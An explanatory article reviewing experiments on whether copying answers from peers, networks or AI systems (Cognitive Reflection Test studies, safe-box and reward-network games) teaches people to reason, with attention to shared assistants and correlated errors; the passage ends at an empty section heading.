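# Shared AI assistants and people's own reasoning: how the connections between information sources affect analytical skill

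## What it means to keep a skill, and what it means to share a source

An AI assistant is a computer program, such as ChatGPT, that answers questions asked in ordinary language. Suppose twenty students do their homework with the same assistant, which is right nineteen times out of twenty, so nearly all their homework is correct. They then sit an exam without computers. Their marks depend on what each of them can work out alone, which can't be judged from the homework. The question of what people can work out alone also arises for a whole population with a shared assistant, meaning one that a large part of the population consults, so that many people's answers come from one source.

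In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list weakened critical thinking among the risks to human autonomy, by which they mean people's capacity to set goals that reflect their own values and to act on them. More than 100 experts guided the review, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues report that early evidence suggests reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. They call it highly speculative that many small individual losses might add up across society, which is where it starts to matter whether people share an assistant.

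### Intuitive and analytical thinking

Psychologists who study reasoning often divide it into two kinds of process. Intuitive thinking, or System 1, is quick and nearly effortless, like recognising a teacher's face. Analytical thinking, or System 2, is slow and requires concentration and learned rules. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, gives the example of finding the square root of 19,163 without a calculator. No number comes to mind, so a person has to work out the answer. The division is crude and has critics, as Shaw and Nave (2026) acknowledge in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, though they still build on it.

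Intuition sometimes supplies a wrong answer. Frederick put together three problems where this happens and named them the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the best known, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Most people think of 10 cents, because $1.10 splits easily into a dollar and ten cents. But then the bat would cost a dollar, which is only 90 cents more than the ball. If the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, and together they cost 2*x* + 1.00. Setting that equal to 1.10 gives 2*x* = 0.10, so the ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05.

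The other two problems also have tempting wrong answers. If 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, 100 machines make 100 widgets in 5 minutes, but the tempting answer is 100 minutes. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, it covers half the lake on day 47, but the tempting answer is day 24.

Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates. They averaged 1.24 out of 3. A third of them solved none of the problems and 17 percent solved all three. Even at MIT, where scores were highest, fewer than half solved all three. Difficulty with algebra explains only part of these results. People do much better on a similar problem in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The method is identical (the bagel costs 12 cents), but no tempting wrong answer comes to mind, so people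 calculate.

Two features make the test useful for studying copied answers. The solutions are easy to follow once explained, so a person who sees the right answer has a fair chance of recognising it. The problems also need hardly any special knowledge, so a wrong answer often means that the person did not stop to think. But some people lack the arithmetic, and in later experiments many still answered 10 cents even after seeing sums that ruled it out.

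### Working alone and handing work over

A right answer on the test is evidence of reflection only if the person produced it, because someone who copies "5" from a neighbour's sheet gets the same mark. This is why independent generation matters, which means reaching an answer by one's own reasoning before seeing anyone else's. Unaided performance is a person's score on a task done with no assistant and no other people's answers in view. A student can generate an answer independently on Monday, check it with an assistant on Tuesday, and show her unaided performance in Friday's exam.

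Using a tool need not threaten either. The review article *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) uses its title term for physical actions that reduce the mental demands of a task, such as setting a phone reminder or tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. Shaw and Nave reserve the term for strategically delegating a discrete task, such as dividing two numbers on a calculator. The person still decides which numbers to divide and can notice an absurd result. Shaw and Nave contrast offloading with cognitive surrender, their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

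Bengio and colleagues use "cognitive offloading" more broadly, to mean any delegation of mental work that reduces a person's engagement. The narrower sense is more useful here because an accountant using a calculator and a student pasting an essay question into an AI assistant both delegate mental work, but only the accountant still directs and judges it.

### No gain, loss, and sameness

Public debate about AI and thinking often conflates three outcomes: people fail to gain a skill, people lose a skill they had, and a population's answers become alike. Any of these can happen without the other two, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

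Failure to gain a skill is the simplest case. A pupil who has never solved a pair of simultaneous equations hands every exercise to an assistant, and at the end of term she still cannot solve one, though she has lost no skill she had before. *AI会削弱学生批判性思维？* (孙, 2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in the journal *Nature*, reports that the education researcher Yan Lixiang of Tsinghua University found that an AI agent could complete all the assignments in his online course and join the discussions. To detect a missing gain, a researcher has to test pupils unaided on new problems before and after the course, and compare them with pupils who did the same exercises themselves. Without the comparison group, a flat score might just mean the course was bad.

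People can lose only a skill they already had. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 percent lower three months after AI support was introduced. Measuring that loss requires a score from before the AI was introduced. A comparison group of clinicians who worked without AI over the same months would also help, since different patients or a heavier workload can change the scores.

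Losing a skill is easy to confuse with failing to improve it in an experiment that tests people only at the end. If the assistant's users do worse than everyone else once it is removed, they may have got worse, or the others may have improved through practice. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, removed the assistant after about ten minutes and compared its users with people who had never had it. They also recorded how often people gave up, which matters because someone who could solve a problem but no longer tries will get the same score as someone who can't solve it.

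A loss of skill in one field does not imply a loss in another. Paul Kirschner, an educational psychologist whom 孙 quotes, argues that critical thinking depends on knowledge of the particular subject. A drop in skill at detecting tumours is therefore weak evidence about anyone's essays or their score on the reflection test.

Sameness is a property of a population, so testing one person cannot reveal it. In another study that Bengio and colleagues cite, people wrote with the help of a chatbot, and both the opinions in their texts and their own opinions moved towards the ones it suggested. If thousands of people use that chatbot, their views may converge while each of them writes and reasons as well as before. Average scores cannot detect this, so researchers have to compare people with one another, and especially their mistakes. If twenty people all correctly answer "5 cents", their agreement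 is harmless. Correlated errors, meaning mistakes that different people make on the same questions and in the same direction, are worrying because nobody is left to point them out.

Much of the evidence measures none of these things directly. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Those who trusted generative AI and used it routinely reported less reflection and less critical thinking in their coursework. However, the students were describing their own habits, and those who never much liked reflecting may use the assistant more often.

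People are also poor judges of their own reasoning. In a study of young Filipino students that 孙 reports, 63 percent were confident that they could spot fake news, but only 26 percent could. Frederick found something similar with the bat-and-ball problem. People who wrongly answered 10 cents, unaware of the catch, guessed that 92 percent of others would get the problem right, while people who correctly answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent.

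### Who can see whom

Drawing the people and sources as a network makes it easier to study what sharing a source does. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) sets out the standard terms. Each person or AI system is a node. A link joins two nodes that interact, which here means that one can see the other's answers. A hub is a node with far more links than most, and in the extreme case nearly every other node links directly to it.

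Connectivity covers both how many others each person can see and how few steps information needs to reach everyone. A common measure is closeness centrality, which is the number of other people in the network divided by the total number of steps it takes one person to reach them all. A person one step from everyone else scores 1. Longer routes lower the score, and a person who can reach nobody scores 0 by convention.

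Three groups of twenty people could be connected in different ways. In the first, nobody sees anyone else's answers. In the second, everyone sees everyone else's. In the third, each person sees only the answers of the same assistant, which is the group's hub.

| Twenty people who see | Links in the network | Sources each person sees | Closeness of each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
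| one another | 190 | 19 | 1 |
| one assistant | 20 | 1 | 0.51 |

The last figure comes from counting one step to the assistant and two steps, through the assistant, to each of the other nineteen people. That makes 39 steps to reach 20 nodes, and 20/39 is about 0.51. This figure is too high because it assumes that information travels along the two-step routes. If Ana works out the bat-and-ball problem and types her reasoning into the assistant, Ben does not normally receive it when he asks the same question an hour later. The assistant gives answers to each person, but little passes between the people, so in practice the third group is more like twenty separate pairs, each made up of one person and the same assistant.

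All three groups now get the bat-and-ball problem. If they resemble Frederick's respondents, who got about 41 percent of the items right, roughly eight people in each group will find the right answer, 5 cents, unaided. Among the people who see nobody, the number stays at eight. People who see one another's answers will see mostly 10s with a sizeable minority of 5s, and some will wonder why. *Analytical reasoning task reveals limits of social learning in networks* (Rahwan, Krasnoshtan and colleagues, 2014) tested groups of twenty in several such arrangements and found that right answers spread through most of the connected groups but the habit of reasoning did not. In the group with the assistant, all twenty can get "5 cents" within seconds, so we can't tell from a perfect score how many of them reflected, if any.

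The shared assistant's mistakes are also distributed differently. Suppose each of the twenty people had a private source that was right 95 percent of the time, with errors independent of everyone else's. On a typical question, one person would get a wrong answer and the other nineteen could correct it. If all twenty instead shared one source of the same accuracy, they would all get the right answer to nineteen questions in twenty and the same wrong answer to the remaining one. The average accuracy is identical, but sharing a source removes the disagreement that might have led someone to check.

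### Where an assistant stops resembling a peer

Peers and an assistant are alike in the way that matters most for learning, because both can give a person an answer to adopt without understanding it. Neither a peer's answer nor an assistant's is guaranteed to be correct, so the person still has to decide whether to think. The other differences between them are large and do not all support the same conclusion.

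One difference is timing. In the experiment by Rahwan and colleagues, everyone had to answer each question alone before seeing any neighbour's response, whereas an assistant is available at any time, including before the person has read the question properly. Thomas Nygren of Uppsala University, another of the researchers in 孙's account, encourages students to form their own view and reasons before asking the AI, which would make a habit of the order the experiment required.

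An assistant can also explain its answers, for example by setting out the algebra line by line, whereas Rahwan's participants saw only their neighbours' responses. This is the best reason to doubt that findings about copying from peers apply unchanged to assistants. People easily grasp the problems in the Cognitive Reflection Test once someone explains them, so a person who reads an assistant's explanation might well do better next time. But people may not read it. Some of Yan's students avoided AI tools that kept asking them to explain their reasoning and compare answers, and preferred ChatGPT, which gave the answer straight away. Rosen (2026), in *Is AI making us dumber?*, similarly distinguishes AI that replaces effort, which can weaken learning, from tools that guide people, which may help them keep their skills.

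AI assistants also differ from peers in accuracy. A random peer among Frederick's respondents was wrong more often than right, which gave people a reason to be suspicious. Shaw and Nave describe AI as highly accurate in structured tasks and brittle in open-ended ones. When an assistant is nearly always right on the questions people can check, copying its answers is sensible on any given day. Checking also catches fewer errors, so people have less reason to stay in practice.

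Hemmatian and colleagues also describe a difference between human and AI hubs. A human expert whom everybody consults can handle only so many questions, which slows the group down, but is accountable and good at noticing when something is odd. They conjecture that an AI hub, which has no such bottleneck, would speed up agreement. On hard problems with many tempting half-solutions, they expect it to make a group agree too early unless someone deliberately builds in variety. The conjecture is based on earlier work with human groups, in which densely connected networks did well on easy problems and less efficient networks did better on hard ones because they preserved more alternatives.

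Finally, an assistant may change in response to the people who use it. If a developer trains later versions on what users write, the missing routes between Ana and Ben slowly open through the next model, and her reasoning could then reach him. But by then, much of what users write may be text they took from the assistant, which adds no independent thinking. Hemmatian and colleagues' list of known AI failures includes an extreme form of this called model collapse, in which models degrade when developers retrain them on machine-generated text.

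## The 2014 network experiment: right answers spread, reasoning did not

Someone who answers "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem and then sees a neighbour's "5" may realise that her first impression misled her, so she slows down on later problems and does better on them too. Rahwan and colleagues call this the contagion of analytical processing, or process contagion. Or she may see that 5 works, write it down and answer the next problem as hastily as before. This is output contagion, in which the correct answer spreads without the reasoning behind it. Her answer to a single problem would be the same in both cases, so Rahwan and colleagues gave people several in a row.

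### Five groups of twenty

The experiment took place at the University of Oregon. It involved 100 people with an average age just under 20, according to the university's press release *Oregon study* (2014), in five sessions of 20. Each person sat at a computer, and the researchers randomly assigned everyone a position in a network. That position determined whose answers appeared on their screen, regardless of where they sat in the room.

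In the baseline session, participants had no links and worked alone. In another, everyone saw everyone else's answers. The other three networks fell in between. One was a random graph, where chance decides which pairs are linked, and one had hubs. The last was highly clustered, meaning that a person's neighbours were mostly linked to one another. In such a network, an answer can circulate within one group for some time before it reaches the others.

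Everyone worked on the lily-pad, widget and bat-and-ball problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each problem came up five times in a row. People answered alone the first time, and on the other four trials they could see what their neighbours had entered in earlier rounds. Nobody told them which answers were right. Every correct answer on every trial earned money, so people had reason to think on the first trial and to correct themselves later. Four other problems came from a numeracy test, according to *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* (Girard, Pavlov and Wilson, 2016), a draft paper on a similar experiment. Rahwan's team judged these four either too easy or too hard for comparing the networks.

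The repeated trials distinguish the spread of answers from the spread of reasoning. If only answers spread, a group should improve from the first trial of a problem to the fifth, then fall back on the first trial of the next problem, when there is nothing to copy. If reasoning spreads, the group should also do better on the first trial of the third problem than on the first trial of the first problem.

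Both comparisons need the baseline group, because people who see the same question five times may correct themselves without help, and the third problem may be easier than the first. Rahwan and colleagues therefore tested whether each connected group improved more than the baseline group over the same trials or problems. They ran logistic regressions and looked for an interaction between network type and trial, or between network type and problem.

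### Answers spread, but everyone started again on the next problem

Girard and colleagues report that only 25, 20 and 28 percent of first answers to the three problems, which people gave on their own, were correct. Over the next four trials, the right answers spread through the fully connected, random and hub-based groups, which improved significantly more than the baseline group. The clustered group did not improve significantly more than the baseline group.

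Rahwan and colleagues suspected that answers had to pass through too many people in the clustered network. To check, they compared closeness centrality with accuracy on the last trial of each problem for the 80 people in the four connected groups. The correlation was r(78) = .38, so closeness accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in final accuracy. Part of this correlation must come from differences between whole sessions, because everyone in the fully connected group has a closeness of 1. With only four sessions, that makes the correlation weaker evidence about individual positions than it seems.

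People's first answers did not improve from one problem to the next significantly more in any connected group than in the baseline group (all *z* values were below 1.05, where the usual threshold is about 1.96, and all *p* values were above .28). Even after people had seen that a strange-looking answer was worth adopting, and had adopted it, their first answers to the next problem were no better than those of people who had seen no one else's answers.

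Rahwan and colleagues call this an "unreflective copying bias". They argue that copying is useful because it lets a learner adopt something that works without the effort of understanding why. But a learner who doesn't understand why it works may also copy the wrong part of it. In this experiment people copied only the number, although copying the decision to stop and think would have earned them more money and required no special skill.

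The name is a little unfair to the participants. The right answer began as a minority view, and nobody had marked it as right. If people had copied blindly, the tempting wrong answer would have spread instead. Many of them must have checked the number they saw, which requires some reflection, but they didn't start the next problem in the same frame of mind. There may also have been less to copy than the name suggests, since a "5" on a screen doesn't show how a neighbour arrived at it. Someone who expected to see better answers a moment later risked only one of five payments by guessing first. The results can't show whether participants guessed for that reason or because they had failed to learn.

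### No gain is not a loss

The University of Oregon publicized the result as damage to people's analytical thinking. Its press release said that people who rely on their social groups "pre-empt the motivation for independent analytical thinking". *Brain Drain*, a magazine piece from the university, warned that repeatedly turning to one's network "may stunt your analytical ability". Barlow, the university's science writer, titled his article *UO study says networking cuts down on thinking skills*.

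Rahwan and colleagues found no such loss. It would have shown up as connected people doing worse than the baseline group on the first trials of later problems, but they found no significant difference in either direction. They also did not find that people with more connections reasoned worse. Their only result about how connected people were is that better-connected people did better on final answers, when they could see their neighbours' answers.

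Rahwan and colleagues put it more cautiously, writing that people may get better information through connectivity "without necessarily being able to generate similar insights independently". The journal article, as quoted in *Brain Drain*, concludes that social learning fixes the problem of hasty intuition "but only superficially", and that it "helps society as a whole thrive despite this bias". Azim Shariff, one of the four researchers, told the University of Oregon's press office that people came to the next problem of the same kind "as if they had learned nothing", which would mean that their skill stayed the same.

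Shariff's co-author Jean-François Bonnefon warned that people who imitate solutions become dependent on their network, and Shariff warned that a society of imitators would create no new knowledge. Both predictions concern what happens over years, when people can choose whether to work things out at all. The experiment couldn't test them, because it took place in a single session and everyone had to answer each problem alone before seeing other people's answers.

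### How large a difference twenty people could miss

A result of "no significant difference" is only as good as the experiment's ability to find one. Suppose a quarter of the baseline group solves the last problem on the first trial, which is about the rate in this experiment. With 20 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' shares is

√(0.25 × 0.75/20 + 0.25 × 0.75/20) ≈ 0.14.

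A difference normally has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, which here means 27 percentage points. If 5 of the 20 baseline people solved the problem, 10 or 11 of the 20 connected people would have to solve it for the difference to be significant. The table shows roughly how often such a comparison would detect a real effect.

| True share of connected people who solve the problem (baseline 25%) | Chance of a significant result |
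|---|---|
| 12.5% (skill halved) | 18% |
| 35% | 11% |
| 45% | 27% |
| 60% | 63% |
| 68% | 80% |

So if exposure to good answers had raised the share of people reasoning correctly from 25 to 45 percent, a large improvement, an experiment of this size would have missed it about three times in four. It would also have missed a halving of the skill more than four times in five. The small sample therefore makes it as hard to infer a loss from the results as a gain.

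If anything, these figures are too low, because Rahwan and colleagues compared improvement between problems, and an improvement includes the noise of two measurements. If each answer is independent, the standard error rises to about 0.19 and the threshold to about 38 points. Pooling the 80 connected people against the 20 in the baseline would have lowered the threshold, but the paper reports separate tests for each network.

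People in a network see one another's answers, so a few early right or wrong ones can sway the whole group. Twenty people in one network are therefore not twenty independent observations, and Girard and colleagues argue that each network experiment is "in some sense a single data point". Rahwan and colleagues ran one session for each type of network, so their finding that clustered networks fail to spread answers rests on a single group, and a second clustered group could easily have spread them.

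The problems add some noise because people may have seen them before. *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test* (Stieger and Reips, 2016) found that 44 percent of 2,272 people had already seen the test or something like it, and that these people scored higher. A student who remembers the answer "5 cents" from a website gets the same score as one who worked it out.

The experiment makes it unlikely that most of the people who adopted a right answer went on to tackle the next problem analytically. An effect that large would probably have shown up even in groups of 20.

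### A partial replication

Girard and colleagues came closest to repeating the experiment. They split 52 students at an Australasian university into four sessions, with ten rounds per question, and included the widget problem. Students chose from "at least 50 minutes", "less than 50 minutes" and "I am not sure" instead of typing a number. The share of correct answers rose from 41 to 60 percent over the ten rounds. But in every session, the group's final decision was whichever definite answer had been ahead at the start. In three of Rahwan's four connected groups, by contrast, the right answer won even though the wrong one was several times more common at first.

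Girard and colleagues suggest that the answer format explains the difference. A student who sees "5 minutes" can put the number back into the problem and check it, whereas "less than 50 minutes" is much harder to check. If they are right, answers spread in 2014 because they were easy to check, and would spread less reliably where checking is hard. We can't tell from their experiment whether reasoning spreads, since it had no unconnected group for comparison.

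Girard and colleagues, who teach mathematics, also think that the main finding of 2014 was "completely obvious". Participants had 15 to 30 seconds to read their neighbours' answers and revise their own, whereas Girard and colleagues expect learning a new way of thinking to take days. This is a good objection to any claim that answers can never teach reasoning. But days may not be necessary, because in other experiments people improved on new problems within a single session. Unlike Rahwan's participants, those people either could talk or found out whether they were right.

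### Giving reasons along with answers

In the 2014 experiment, people saw numbers but no explanations. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) tested how much the lack of explanations matters. They divided 226 first-year students in Lyon into twelve groups averaging 19 people. Each student first worked alone on the bat-and-ball problem and a logic puzzle. In the puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at unmarried John, and if she isn't, married Paul is looking at her. Most people say it can't be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

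Students in six of the groups then discussed the problems with up to eight people sitting around them, while students in the other six could only look at their neighbours' answers in silence. In the groups that talked, the right answer spread rapidly, even though the students who were wrong were mostly very sure of themselves. It spread from 2 students out of 14 in one group and from 3 out of 24 in another. In one discussion group, nobody had the right answer at the start or at the end. In the silent groups, students improved no faster than they had while working alone.

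That last result seems to contradict Rahwan and colleagues, who found that bare answers spread well in three networks. One possible reason is that Rahwan's team paid people for each right answer, while the Lyon students were told to reach a consensus. Seating may also matter. Students who see only the people around them form something like a clustered network, because students sitting next to each other have mostly the same neighbours, and in 2014 the clustered group was the one where answers failed to spread.

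Claidière and colleagues then tested people online to separate the influence of a majority, an authority and an argument. People answered the Linda puzzle, received some information and could then change their answer. The table covers those who first gave the tempting wrong answer.

| What people received | Share who switched to the right answer |
|---|---|
| News that 45 of 50 earlier participants gave the right answer | 0% |
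| The same news, with an argument for each answer | 62% |
| The right answer, from the experimenters | 39% |
| The right answer from the experimenters, with an argument | 78% |

The experimenters' word is the closest of these to an answer from an AI assistant, because it comes from a single source that people have reason to trust. It persuaded many people, but few of them understood what they had accepted. Only 7 of the 22 who switched on the experimenters' word alone could give a complete argument for the answer, compared with 25 of the 40 who had also received an argument. Some of those 25 may not have understood the argument either, since a person can paraphrase one a minute after reading it without understanding it.

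There is some evidence that they did more than paraphrase. In a further experiment, Claidière and colleagues gave people incomplete arguments, such as the remark that Linda's marital status made no difference. Fewer people found these convincing, but 18 of the 26 who switched wrote out a complete argument, including steps that nobody had shown them. Arguments passed along a chain of people for eight generations were as convincing at the end as at the start. However, all of this concerns one puzzle, and being able to explain it doesn't show that people would do better on a different one.

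### Whether the reasoning carries over

Trouche, Sander and Mercier did test people on different problems in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. They first confirmed that reasons help on the reflection test. They gave 42 students in Paris a single written argument by an earlier participant, with no sign of how confident its author was. Students who had a problem wrong and read an argument for the right answer corrected themselves 45 percent of the time. No student with the right answer gave it up for a wrong one. In later experiments, adults and ten-year-olds solved a problem alone, discussed it in a group and then worked alone on new problems, where many applied what they had understood.

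*Teams Make You Smarter* (Maciejovsky, Sutter and colleagues, 2010) describes a larger set of experiments with a comparison group. They used the Wason selection task, in which people see four cards, such as E, K, 2 and 7, and choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most people turn over the E, often with the 2. The right choice is the E and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, whereas nothing behind the 2 could. Typically, only about a tenth of people choose correctly.

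Students first tried one such problem alone. Then they bid for cards in a market that paid them for holding the right pair, either by themselves or in teams of two who could confer. Afterward, everyone solved eight new card problems alone. Among students who had failed the first problem, former team members solved 56 percent of the new ones after ten rounds of bidding, compared with 28 percent for those who had bid by themselves. In a second market, with less informative prices, the figures were 44 and 27 percent. After thirty rounds, they were 52 and 43 percent, and the difference was no longer significant, perhaps because the solo bidders had had time to catch up. The ten-round sessions lasted about 95 minutes, long compared with Rahwan's trials but far less than a day.

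Conversation may not explain all of the learning. Both groups found out after each round what their cards had earned, so they had feedback on whether they were right, and the solo bidders learned something too. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) found that competitive auctions taught people as much as ordinary group work did, and that people applied what they learned to new problems. They attributed this to the payoff feedback and the pooling of information. Rahwan's participants could pool information, but nobody told them whether they were right, so the lack of feedback could explain the lack of transfer just as well as the lack of reasons could.

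The two kinds of problem also differ in what people can carry over from one problem to the next. The new card problems had the same logical structure as the old one, so anyone who had grasped why the 7 matters could apply the idea again. Across all three of Maciejovsky and colleagues' studies, 87 percent of students solved either nearly all of the eight new problems or almost none, as one would expect if they either had the rule or didn't. The problems in the Cognitive Reflection Test share no such rule. Understanding why the ball costs 5 cents doesn't help people solve the lily pad problem, except by making them suspicious of the first answer that comes to mind. People who exchange reasons can therefore learn a method from one another without becoming more reflective in general.

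Justin Sulik, Charles Efferson and Ryan McKay ran an experiment on how people form beliefs as well as which beliefs they end up with (abstract reprinted in Lewis, 2021, *Bias Training*). They found that a general way of thinking can pass between people, but the habit that social information strengthened was jumping to conclusions on too little data.

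## Two experiments on whether copied solutions teach anything

The problems in two later experiments all followed one hidden rule, unlike the reflection problems of the 2014 experiment. Each copied solution was therefore also a clue to the rule, and anyone who worked out the rule could solve the later problems alone. As in 2014, people couldn't talk to one another or explain what they had done.

### Copying the order of four keys

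In *Social information can potentiate understanding despite inhibiting cognitive effort*, Derex and Boyd (2018) had 176 students at Arizona State University play a computer game about opening safe boxes. Each box shows a coloured square made up of four triangles (left, top, right and bottom) and comes with four keys, which are squares of the same kind. The player drops the keys into four slots, and only one of the 24 possible orders opens the box.

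In the easy version of the game, one triangle on each key has to match the colour of the triangle in the same position on the box. This is the left triangle on the first key, the top on the second, the right on the third and the bottom on the fourth, so the matching triangle moves clockwise. The colours change with every box, so remembering an old solution doesn't help, but the rule stays the same. Players knew that there was a rule but not what it was.

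Each student had 40 trials of 30 seconds and earned 50 cents for each box they opened. If they tried a wrong order, they got the same box again on the next trial. Some students played alone and others in anonymous groups of four. During the first 30 trials, when one group member opened a box, those still stuck on it saw the winning order on their next trial. Group members never saw one another's failed attempts. After trial 30 the help stopped without warning, and everyone played the last ten trials alone.

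At trial 30, group members had an estimated 99 percent chance of opening their box, compared with 34 percent for solo players. By trial 40, after ten trials without help, the figures were 57 and 42 percent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. At the end, Derex and Boyd asked everyone to write down the rule. An estimated 54 percent of group members and 40 percent of solo players could do so, and this difference was not significant either. Among those who could not, one wrote that they had no idea and another guessed "Arranging the tiles by chromatic order".

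The group members saw plenty of examples. They opened 18 boxes on average during the first 30 trials, and each success reveals far more about the rule than a failure does. Yet only about half of the group members could state the rule afterwards, so Derex and Boyd conclude that these players put less thought into each example. To measure this, Derex and Boyd estimated how many boxes a player had to open to have a better than even chance of knowing the rule.

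| Player | Boxes opened before an even chance of knowing the rule |
|---|---|
| Playing alone | 3 |
| In a group where nobody knows the rule yet | 7 |
| In a group where one member knows it and supplies the rest | 23 |

The last row is the closest this experiment comes to an assistant that always has the answer. Players earned the same 50 cents whether they copied a solution or understood it, and they had no reason to expect the supply of solutions to end.

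However, the table probably exaggerates the difference in effort. A solo player with no idea of the rule needs 12 or 13 guesses per box on average, even if she never repeats an order, so opening three boxes by luck would take her nearly all of the 40 trials. Many of the solo players who got that far must already have understood something, whereas a group member could open any number of boxes without understanding anything. Solo players also had more time to look at each box before it opened. Better evidence that group members made little effort is that they learned little from the many boxes they opened.

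### When almost nobody finds the rule alone

In the hard version, the matching triangle goes from top to right to left to bottom, an arbitrary sequence. Only 3 of 40 solo players worked it out, compared with about a third of the 56 group members. The group members, who had copied earlier, were also significantly more successful than the solo players at trial 40, after ten trials of working alone.

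Solo players mostly failed because they had too few examples to learn from. In the hard version, 28 percent of them never opened a single box, compared with 15 percent in the easy one. (Trying all 24 orders once would have guaranteed a success, but players couldn't take notes and evidently lost track.) A group has more chances to be lucky. If everyone guesses blindly without repeating an order, a solo player has a 5 in 24 chance, or 21 percent, of opening a box within five trials. The chance that at least one of four players does so is

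1 − (19/24)⁴ ≈ 61%.

One lucky guess then gives all four players an example to study. Derex and Boyd argue that copying makes people put less effort into each example but gives them examples they could not have found themselves, and that the extra examples matter more when a problem is hard enough. Even so, two thirds of group members never found the rule, although they saw 13 successful orders on average.

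Derex and Boyd report that 8 of the 14 groups found the rule, more than expected if one clever member had found it alone and the rest had picked it up. If four solo players each have a 3 in 40 chance of finding the rule, at least one of them should find it 27 percent of the time, or in about 4 groups of 14. In each of the 8 successful groups, the first person to find the rule had already seen solutions by others. Other people's lucky guesses therefore seem to have helped even the cleverest members. They weren't needed in the easy version, where the same calculation gives an 87 percent chance that a group of four would contain someone who could find the rule alone.

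It is unclear whether being in a group helped more in the hard version than in the easy one. Group members led by about 14 percentage points in the easy version and 25 in the hard one, but the difference of about 11 points has a standard error of about 13, so it could easily be due to chance. Derex and Boyd's main analysis also treats members of the same group as independent of one another, which they were not. The hard version is good evidence that copying can leave people with a skill they would otherwise lack. The main reason to think copying helps more with hard problems than with easy ones is that people can't learn from examples they never see.

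### A strategy that AI players found

Students in a group can only copy solutions that at least one of them finds, whereas an AI system can search much further. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, point to the board game Go, in which human players have improved since AI programs showed them moves that no human tradition had produced. The team, which includes Derex and Rahwan, tested whether people could learn a strategy discovered by an AI and pass it on after the AI was gone.

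Their 1,155 online participants played on "reward networks". A player makes ten moves between positions on a screen, and each move gains or loses points. The player sees only the links out of the current position. The obvious strategy, taking the best link every time, earns at most 200 points a move, or 2,000 in total. A player can earn more by accepting three losses of 50 points each to reach a part of the network where every move can earn 400, for a maximum of 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650 points. Every network was new to the player, so memorising a path was useless, but this better strategy worked on all of them.

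Only one of 600 participants in populations without AI found this strategy. Practice didn't help, since people in the first generation avoided losses more and more as they played. One participant explained that choosing the negative options "makes no sense, after all". The AI players were small programs that learned by trial and error. They also settled on the short-sighted plan at first, but they played so many games that they found the better one within about five minutes.

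Brinkmann and colleagues set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first-generation players were AI. All other players were human.

Each newcomer first tried two networks alone, then saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. Participants knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. They then went through the same cycle on four networks:

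1. They watched a replay of the chosen player's moves.
2. They repeated those moves, gaining points for correct ones and losing points for mistakes.
3. They solved the same network alone and saw how their solution compared with the one they had watched.

Finally, they solved four new networks with nobody to copy, so this stage measures unaided performance. The next generation could learn from these solutions. Each person's bonus depended on their own score and on the scores of those who learned from them, which gave people a financial reason to do well.

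### How far it spread and how long it lasted

In all 15 populations that began with AI players, someone in the next generation averaged more than 2,000 points, which is only possible with the better strategy. In nine of the 15, someone did so in every later generation. In the other six, nobody in the last generation did. Among the 15 all-human populations, only the one with the lone discoverer had anyone who averaged more than 2,000 points, and four other people there learned the strategy.

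A population counted as having kept the strategy even if only one player per generation had learned it, so "nine out of 15" doesn't show how many people did. The average scores are more informative.

| Average score | Began with AI players | All human |
|---|---|---|
| Second generation | 1,887 | 1,482 |
| Fifth generation | 1,815 | 1,586 |

The populations that began with AI players were still ahead at the end, but their lead had shrunk from 405 points to 229, partly because the all-human populations improved.

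Brinkmann and colleagues also asked people to describe their strategy in writing, before and after the four rounds of watching and trying. Later generations never saw these descriptions, so nobody could have copied them. In the later generations of populations that began with AI players, 2.7 percent of people mentioned accepting losses before they had watched anyone and 39.8 percent did afterwards, compared with 1.9 percent afterwards in the all-human populations. Roughly four in ten people in the first group had therefore gained an idea they could put into words, many of them from people who had never played alongside the AI.

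The populations also became more alike in whom they learned from. In the second generation, 90 percent of participants chose to learn from an AI player. By the fifth generation, everyone's chain of teachers led back to an AI player. The loss of variety that accompanied the gain in skill did no harm in this task because the AI players had found the best strategy.

In a press release about the experiment, *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026), Thomas Eisenmann, one of the lead researchers, contrasts the result with the common worry that AI will make people more dependent. He says that people can develop new skills from machine discoveries if they can understand them. This is a fair reading, but the participants had no opportunity to become dependent, because the AI players could only demonstrate and nobody could consult them during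 the final four networks. An assistant that stays available is more like the group member in the safe-box game who gave the others every solution.

### What stopped the strategy from spreading

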